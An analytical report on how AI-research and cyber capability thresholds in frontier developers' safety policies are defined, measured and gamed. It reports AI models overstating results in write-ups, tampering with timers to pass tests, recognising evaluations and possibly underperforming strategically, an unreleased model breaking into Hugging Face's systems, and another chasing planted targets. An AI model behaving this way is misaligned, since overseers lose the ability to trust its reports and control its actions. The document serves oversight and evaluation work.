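Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The argument was that METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, and that these are the policy's two criteria.

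One can argue that the threshold has not yet been crossed because METR's main estimate is 1.9, below the required 2, and falls to 1.4 with other developers' models. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the *fastest* extended period without much help from AI, but METR compared recent progress with the average for the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest qualifying period was 20% faster than that average, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

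The case that the threshold has already been crossed also rests on details. If we take METR's interval at face value, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. And the word "expect" allows Anthropic to count a doubling that hasn't fully arrived.

Cotra and Anthropic had much the same facts but could reach different verdicts because the policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. If the threshold applied as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out a doubling with 90% confidence, Anthropic had crossed it by July. If Anthropic needed to be 90% sure that progress had doubled, it still hadn't crossed the threshold in November. Adding a sentence to the policy that stated the required confidence would have prevented most of this dispute.

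Anthropic ended the argument about its status on November 10 with a second amendment. It had determined that it met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on anything it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model and the amendment concerns the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

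It makes sense to judge this kind of threshold by expectation, because evidence of a speed-up arrives late. METR thinks the line may have been crossed by July 15, and Anthropic made its determination 118 days later. If research was moving at double speed, those 118 days would have produced nearly eight months of normal progress.

But an outsider can check an observation more easily than an expectation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR couldn't publish. Readers have little reason to suspect a convenient forecast this time, because the company's private view was the more worrying one. They should be more suspicious if a company uses an unpublished forecast to show that it is still below the threshold.

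A law would face the same difficulty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. A regulator enforcing a speed limit would need to know the normal speed, have access to unreleased models, and say how large an error it would tolerate.

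### Evidence from tasks and from autonomy

Models' results on separate research tasks are less dramatic than the rate of progress. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 7, 2026), two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results can't be fairly compared with those of the first two.

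This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace Anthropic's research staff, since inventing methods is a central part of their work. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling, because people at Anthropic still choose which ideas to pursue, and an assistant that runs their experiments in a tenth of the time can speed up the whole company even if it has no good ideas. The overstated write-ups point to a risk in that arrangement, since researchers who delegate experiments depend on honest reports of the results.

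A test like Epoch AI's works only with a method that isn't in the models' training data. Once the method is public, the next models will probably be trained on it, so evaluators would need a steady supply of unpublished methods.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research on leading projects lasting several weeks.

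As tests run out, an evaluator's verdict depends more on what the company is willing to share, and by September METR was relying mainly on the developer. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and supplemented these with a few tests of its own. Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

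A measure of autonomy moved faster than any of these. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, reports how Anthropic graded its own work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, a person sets a general goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. The share of Anthropic's AI research at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. By then, more than 90% was at level 3, where people and AI collaborate, or above, and none was at level 5.

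In Anthropic's example of level 4, an engineer gives Claude a report of an overnight fault in a data system and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, runs the system again and compares the results. This is real responsibility, but Anthropic also gives this sort of assignment to early-career and mid-career staff.

The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the rate of progress hasn't quite doubled. These figures are compatible because some of the increase may come from staff delegating work that earlier models could already handle. Anthropic also concedes that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective. And because the 26% measures the amount of work rather than its value, a thousand routine repairs could count for more than one decision about what to train next.

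### What each definition would have concluded

| Definition of "automated AI research" | Verdict | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Crossed | November 2025 at two hours, February 2026 at eight |
| The same tasks, with 80% success | Not crossed by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Inventing a training method as good as a recent human one | Not crossed | October 2026 |
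| Replacing an entry-level researcher | Not crossed, on poor evidence | February 2026 |
| Replacing the entire research staff | Not close | November 2026 |
| AI leading at least a quarter of the research | Crossed | August 2026 |
| AI doing any of the measured research with full autonomy | Not crossed | August 2026 |
| AI progress doubled, as observed | Too close to call | July to October 2026 |
| AI progress doubled, as expected | Crossed | November 2026 |

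The first two rows use METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as a stand-in for Anthropic's own task tests, which were different. The threshold of a quarter in the sixth row is invented, because Anthropic set none for that measure.

The task-based definition was met first. Treating this as proof of automated research would have been premature, as METR's later verdict on Opus 4.6 makes fairly clear. But the definition would have worked well as an early-warning threshold, because it was crossed between five and eight months before the July date on which progress may have doubled. Replacing the entire staff is at the other extreme. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged the model not close to that, in the same week that the company declared the threshold met under the policy's other condition. If the policy had contained only the staff condition, Anthropic would still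 be reporting that the threshold had not been crossed.

The entry-level researcher might have been a useful middle option between the two, but the only public verdict on it rests on 16 people's answers, on a scale that stopped at "<50%". Anthropic could ask more people the same question, using a finer scale, with far less effort than METR's eleven weeks took.

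## How thresholds are gamed and how to catch it

Even with a larger survey and a finer scale, Anthropic would still choose the question and the people who answer it, and either choice can change the verdict on the same model. In the broad sense that matters for safety, gaming is anything that changes a model's score on a capability scale without changing how dangerous the model is. It needn't be deliberate. A tester who forgets to give a model its tools lowers its score as much as one who leaves them out on purpose.

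Companies have reasons to push scores up or down, since a high score helps sell a product and a low one postpones expensive safeguards. Most tricks for raising a score can also lower one, so someone reviewing a safety threshold can learn from the tricks used in leaderboards, contracts and car advertisements.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

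The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the measure M is the true quantity G plus random error:

M = G + error.

Picking the highest M selects partly for ability and partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In AI, a company might train ten versions of a model and release the one with the best coding score. If ability and luck contribute equally to the variance in scores, the ability of a version that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is the easiest of the four to correct, because a tester who knows the size of the error can move the score toward the average by the right amount.

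In extremal Goodhart, the measure works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Tests of laboratory troubleshooting may have the same fault. People who answer such questions well have usually spent years working in a lab, so among people the score is a fair sign of practical skill. Models now outscore the experts despite having no hands-on experience, and nobody has established what a score means in that range. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate, because the shift from working to failing can be sharp.

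Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that does not affect what it is meant to track. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this can happen when developers train a model to score well with an automatic judge. Good answers tend to be long because they are informative. If the judge has learned to favour length, the model learns to write longer answers that are no better. A safety test can fail in the same way. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens lowers its score on a pathogen test, but the knowledge remains in the model, and someone who steals the model can train the refusals away and use that knowledge.

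In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the measurer's exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer that dislikes a regulator's threshold can game it in the same way, and so can the model under test. The 2022 paper described the models it studied as too weak to manipulate their judge on purpose, but called it entirely plausible that later ones would.

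Optimising hard for a flawed measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. If very large errors are common enough, optimising the measure can worsen results on the true goal. A test's worst mistakes therefore matter more to a reviewer than its average accuracy. For example, a scoring program that is right on 99 tasks but gives full marks for an empty file on the hundredth is nearly harmless until a model or developer starts searching for high scores.

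### Redefining the job: OpenAI, Microsoft and AGI

People game a role-based threshold mainly by rewriting the job description or choosing who judges it. The longest-running example is a contract. Anthropic also rewrote the job description, whatever its reasons, when it changed the standard in its threshold from one entry-level researcher to its whole research staff.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition applies a role-based level to the whole economy, but it doesn't list the jobs, set a success rate or give a date for the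 human comparison.

Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. The company that would gain from the declaration therefore controlled whether it was made. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time, because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy. Thresholds are probably often loose because people don't argue over the wording of a threshold they never expect to reach.

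The companies later agreed, in 2023, that to count as AGI, OpenAI's systems would also have to be able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a different thing. A mediocre system could pass if it had a billion paying customers, and a brilliant one might earn nothing if OpenAI kept it for its own research. The threshold also left room for argument, because the condition was the *ability* to generate the money, and two companies can disagree for years about profits that nobody has made yet.

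In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise expire in 2030. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the revenue share at roughly 20%, so for every $10 billion of revenue, about $2 billion depended on the panel's decision. Transformer adds that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. An independent panel is an improvement, but without a published definition, its decision could depend on who is chosen to sit on it.

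| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, if the contract followed the charter | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | Not made public | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
| April 2026 | No longer matters to the payments | Nobody |

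A joint statement in February 2026 said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but two months later they no longer mattered. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

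OpenAI never used the clause, so it never made a false declaration. But over seven years the parties changed the definition, then changed who would judge whether it had been met, and then paid to remove the question altogether. None of these changes depended on what OpenAI's models could do. Two companies with expensive lawyers and billions of dollars at stake couldn't turn "outperform humans at most work" into a term they were willing to rely on, so a safety framework that uses similar words will probably do no better.

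The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with agreements that avoid this trouble. Catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster, increasingly depend on measurements such as the wind speed at a named place. In biotech mergers, a later payment may depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. These triggers leave little to argue about, though a bond tied to wind speed still needs a gauge that works in a hurricane.

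### Training to the test and publishing the best result

People can game a task-based threshold because it gives them a clear target. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills students in exam technique. Scores on two tests then become less closely correlated, because the drilling has changed one of the things they had in common. A reviewer can look for the same pattern in a model. If its score jumps on a published test but hardly moves on a new one of the same kind, the developer has probably trained it on the published test or something very similar. This can happen by accident, since questions and answers posted online end up in training data.

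A developer can also get a better score without any training, by testing many versions and publishing only one result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the period the study had data for.

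In the study's simulations, testing just ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the scale that such rankings normally use, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes against the other model, so this method alone could make one of two equally good models look clearly better. The study also tested several private versions on the real site and found the same effect, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

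The result for identical models is the most informative, because the whole gain must come from luck. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred only about 2.5, so most of the benefit comes from the first few tries. The site's statistical method assumes that the published results are a fair sample, and can't detect that someone has withheld the others.

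A developer that wants to keep a model below a safety threshold can test it with ten combinations of prompts and tools and report only the worst result. This will understate the model's ability by as much as the companies on the leaderboard overstated theirs by reporting only their best results. Even an honest team may understate a model's ability if it investigates every surprisingly high score as a possible error and accepts every low one.

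Weak elicitation can result from neglect alone. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had the company complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A checklist takes little effort, but it relies on the developer's word. A reviewer could also ask for the score at several levels of effort, such as one hour of computing, ten hours and a hundred. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

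### Models that exploit the scoring

METR used an AI system to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote during its tests and detected many cases of cheating. A model asked to make a program run faster might, for instance, tamper with the timer instead. METR found that models cheated even though they were aware that users didn't want them to, and it therefore rules out misunderstood instructions as the explanation.

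Even a little undetected cheating can greatly inflate a time horizon, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If one in ten of Opus 4.6's successes at every task length had come from cheating, removing them would cut its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to about eight.

Evaluators usually count a cheating run as a failure, which is right for measuring what the model has shown it can do. But a safety threshold concerns what the model could do, and a model that found a shortcut may have been able to finish the task honestly. Evaluators can get a lower and an upper estimate of the model's capability by scoring all cheating runs as failures and then as successes. If the threshold lies between the two estimates, they have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. A model that knowingly deceives a scoring program has also shown a little of the subterfuge that matters for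 sabotage, which is a separate danger.

Reading a model's reasoning catches some kinds of cheating better than others. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't answer unaided. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so. This suggests that monitoring can catch complicated tricks. If a model can exploit a loophole without writing anything down, an evaluator would have to find the loophole by inspecting the result.

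### Tesla's attentive drivers

A company can easily lower a system's autonomy level without changing the system, just by naming someone as its supervisor. Tesla sold software called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles that it was a Level 2 system, in which the human still counts as the driver.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2021 that the company could achieve full autonomy that year. California DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about such claims. They wrote in a memo that "Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Tesla told the DMV that it was "still firmly in L2", Jin (2021) reported for Reuters.

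The classification let Tesla disclose much less. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that if California had deemed the cars autonomous, Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and that the state makes those reports public. The DMV also publishes each year how often drivers had to take over from self-driving systems. Electrek notes that Tesla reported few autonomous miles under the DMV's definition and said it tested on private roads in California and in states without the same disclosure rules.

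In January 2022 the DMV began to reconsider whether the software belonged under its rules for autonomous vehicles. *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022) quotes its reasons, which included recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations.

The dispute led to a ruling almost four years later, on December 16, 2025, when the DMV adopted a judge's decision that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that Tesla would have an opportunity to fix the problem before any penalty. The violation was in what Tesla told its customers, not in the Level 2 label it had given the regulator.

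The label may well have been accurate, since Moore's private account supported it and contradicted Musk's public one. The case is more useful for anyone writing a threshold because the level could be correct and still not reflect the danger. The risk depended on whether the person named as the driver was watching the road, and the DMV warned that public misunderstanding of the technology could have "tragic consequences". Better software can make drivers less attentive, which raises the risk while the level stays at 2. Because California tied disclosure to the level, the public got less information about software in ordinary customers' cars than about prototypes with professional test drivers.

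An AI developer could do the same by placing an approval button in front of every action and calling the agent supervised. The approval records would usually show this. Someone who approves 500 requests an hour has about seven seconds for each, and someone who hasn't refused anything in a month probably isn't reading them. A reporting rule would be harder to avoid if it depended on how widely people use an agent and what it can do to their systems, rather than on whether it has a supervisor.

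### Systems that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might hide a dangerous skill during the test, or just be more careful than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

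A model can suspect it is being tested without underperforming. Anthropic's audits, which used tools that read a model's internal state, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer knows that the test results may be wrong but can't correct them.

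Deliberate underperformance does the most damage to task-based levels, because they are measured entirely by tests and it would produce the low scores that developers rely on. Tests of whether a system could run or copy itself unaided are just as vulnerable, since they are also made of tasks. What people permit a system to do is safer to measure, because a reviewer can check settings and logs without the model's cooperation. Role-based levels fall in between. A one-week trial is as vulnerable as any other test, but if a developer judges the level from months of real work, a model would have to hold back in front of every colleague who depends on it.

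METR concluded from GPT-5's reasoning that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but that method depends on the reasoning being candid and readable. A useful second check is to compare test results with results on similar work in ordinary use, and to look for an explanation if the model does much better for customers than for evaluators.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Warning sign | Remedy |
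|---|---|
| The developer publishes one score and doesn't say how many versions, prompts or runs it tried | Fix the test and pass mark in advance, and disclose every run |
| The definition changes when a model is close to the line | Log each change, and apply the old and new definitions to the same model |
| The judges work for the developer or gain from the verdict | Give outsiders access to the model and the records |
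| One measure moves and related ones don't, or the human supervisor approves everything | Add a second anchor |
| The reading is just below the line, or was still rising when testing stopped | State a margin, and act when a reading falls inside it |

Fixing a test in advance reduces flexibility. Models saturate tests so quickly that one chosen in January may be useless by summer, and the developer then needs permission to replace it, which makes it possible again to choose a convenient test. Disclosing every run is a less restrictive safeguard, because a reviewer who knows that a score is the best or worst of ten can correct for it. Neither measure helps if the model has trained on the questions. Someone has to guard against that by keeping a set of tasks secret and replacing it as it leaks, which means paying for new tasks and new human baselines.

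A log of changes takes almost no effort to keep. Applying the old and new definitions to the same model requires one more round of testing, but this is more important because it shows whether the new wording changed the verdict. The comparison becomes impossible once the old test is saturated. A log also can't stop a bad change. A complete public history of the AGI clause would have shown that the definition and the judge changed, but Microsoft couldn't have used it to determine which version was right.

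Outside access takes months of skilled people's time and exposes secrets that a developer may have good reasons to protect. An outside evaluator's own rules can also make gaming possible. Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked, but its policy let some of them choose which results to publish. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. A reviewer should ask who pays the evaluator, who chooses which models it sees, and whether the developer can stop it from publishing.

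Using two measures, either of which can trigger safeguards, makes a missed danger less likely and a false alarm more likely. Suppose each measure misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both miss the same dangerous model 4% of the time, but at least one will flag a safe model 19% of the time. The developer has to commit to this rule before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to believe whichever result is more convenient. The gain can disappear if the two measures share a flaw. A staff survey and a productivity figure both rest on the impressions of the same people, and if two sets of tasks run in the same test environment, the model may recognize in both that it is being tested.

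*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that some distortion is unavoidable with any metric, so a threshold needs a safety margin. The margin should be based on the measurement's known errors. Given the 2.3-fold uncertainty in time horizons, a developer with a danger line at 40 hours would have to act at about 17, and would pay for safeguards about four months early if the measurement was right. The margin covers ordinary error but gives little protection against a model that conceals its ability or a test that stops working at the top of its range. It also creates a new line for developers to stay just under, so a reviewer should question a reading of 16.9 hours as closely as one of 39.9.

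## Attaching safety commitments to a level

A threshold can support a safety commitment if four conditions hold. Models have to cross it at about the time the harm becomes much more likely. It has to give enough warning for someone to build the safeguards, beyond any margin for measurement error. Outsiders have to be able to check whether a model has crossed it. And the commitment has to name the action the developer will take, because almost any response could satisfy a promise to respond appropriately.

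| Measure | Tracks the danger | Warns in time | Outsiders can check it | Action it points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human job | Well if the danger needs the whole job, badly if it needs one skill | No | With difficulty, since a fair trial takes months inside a company | None in particular |
| Tasks | Well if the tasks resemble the harmful activity | Yes, until models saturate the test | Yes, with the tasks and the model | None in particular |
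| Able autonomy | Well for escape and self-replication | Yes, if the test counts partial progress | Yes, with the tasks and the model | Stronger containment |
| Permitted autonomy | Well for sabotage, not at all for a stolen model | Barely needs to | Only with access to settings and logs | Withdraw the permission |
| Rate of progress | Well for runaway AI research, not for other dangers | No | Only with internal data | Slow the research |

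These scores are judgements. Tasks come out best overall, but they suggest no particular response, so whoever writes the policy has to supply one.

### How early the warning has to come

Suppose safeguards take s months to build and time horizons double every d months. If the dangerous level is D, the early-warning threshold W belongs at

W = D / 2^(s/d).

METR's latest doubling time for horizons is 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons double 2.5 times (9/3.6) in nine months, growing about 5.7-fold. If safeguards take nine months to prepare, the early-warning threshold should therefore be roughly a sixth of the dangerous level.

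| Time needed for safeguards | Growth in horizons meanwhile | Early-warning threshold for a danger line at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 4 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 1 hour 15 minutes |

A developer starts work when it learns that a model has crossed the early-warning threshold. If it tests only every three months, it may learn this three months late, which moves it from the nine-month row to the twelve-month row. Public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks by November 2026. If the danger line on those tasks is 40 hours, a developer that began work then would have about two months before models reached it.

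The calculation is sensitive to the estimated doubling time. AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks was eight months, which would have put the threshold for nine months' warning at a little under half the dangerous level. Under its revised estimate of 4.7 months, the same threshold would have given only 5.3 months' warning. A policy that fixes the months of warning and recalculates the threshold with each new estimate is probably better than one that fixes the threshold.

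A yes-or-no test of whether a system can replace a researcher can't be used this way because it can't show that a system is, say, a sixth of the way there. The developer could instead watch for a system that can do a lesser job, such as an assistant's, but nobody knows how many months later it could do a scientist's. Surveying staff for probabilities would give some gradation, but it would measure their opinions more than how much progress remains.

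A commitment based on permitted autonomy needs much less warning, because a developer can reduce that autonomy at once. In the summer of 2026, during a hacking test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access.

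This works only on copies the developer controls, and only if the developer notices the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). To protect against theft, a developer needs security in place before the model is worth stealing, and the nine-month calculation applies again.

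### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Developer and danger | Operative wording | Anchor |
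|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI research, High | Like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | A human job, used to describe uplift |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | A human job, or a rate of progress |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Tasks and able autonomy |
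| OpenAI, cyberattack, Critical | Working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or new attack strategies from "only a high level desired goal" | Tasks and able autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost, or AI progress well above its historical rate | A team's jobs, or a rate of progress |
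| Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift, judged by damage |

Both companies define their levels for AI research in terms of jobs and rates. For cyberattack, OpenAI describes the tasks an attacker must do, while Google DeepMind's wording requires a forecast of how much harm the model would add. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what matters, but it is harder to test, and two evaluators with the same test results could disagree about the attackers and reach different verdicts.

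OpenAI fixes both research comparisons at 2024, so the threshold doesn't rise as researchers get better tools. Its Critical rate is fivefold progress, which is much higher than Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress brings an 81-fold gain in a year, and fivefold progress would bring about 59,000-fold. The two baselines differ, but OpenAI's research could clearly speed up far beyond Anthropic's threshold without reaching its own.

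OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the fivefold rate of progress a lagging one. The rate must last for several months before it counts. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of normal progress by the time the condition was met.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. It reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack, meaning that a model might reach the critical level within the next few months. OpenAI's High level can serve the same purpose for its Critical level. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was High for AI research, the first model it had released at that level. OpenAI's written response to that level is tighter security. It says it has the level because the larger safety investments needed for Critical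 should be well under way by the time a model reaches High.

OpenAI has no separate threshold for autonomy. Its 2025 framework split the older "Model Autonomy" category into three parts. Of these, OpenAI kept only AI self-improvement among the dangers it measures closely. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list for further research because it considered accounts of how they would cause harm too immature. The cyber thresholds still include autonomy as a condition, "without human intervention". Under a strict reading, a model that needs one click of approval would not reach the threshold, which is the flaw that Feng and colleagues found in such tests.

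### The first Critical model

OpenAI's application of its cyber threshold is the clearest public case of a developer releasing a model after deciding it had reached the developer's highest danger level.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High for cyberattack |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for its coming model Astra |
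| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations |

The High level came about six months before the first sign of Critical. That warning is useful, but it is three months too short for safeguards that take nine months.

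OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its August conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level. Anthropic's research threshold has no such standard of proof.

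OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the September decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test was therefore saturated, and OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

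Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built a browser attack that, when someone opened a web page file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra had the kind of ability the threshold describes. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because the threshold requires "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", while the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI inferred the breadth from those two cases. Erring in that direction was reasonable, since a model that can break two of the best-defended kinds of software can probably break less well-defended ones. AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra also supported the rating.

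An outsider would find it hard to reproduce the decision. The published results came from Astra with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, not from the version ordinary customers use. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

### The safeguards, and the blank in the framework

OpenAI needed to guard against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra attacking others without being told to. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse such requests and added software that checks requests, with a stricter policy for accounts it considers risky. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

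That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the attempts still succeeded, so OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers might still catch the attacker.

To test whether Astra would misbehave unprompted, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested Astra just after an automatic reviewer had refused it permission, and it never tried to get around the refusal.

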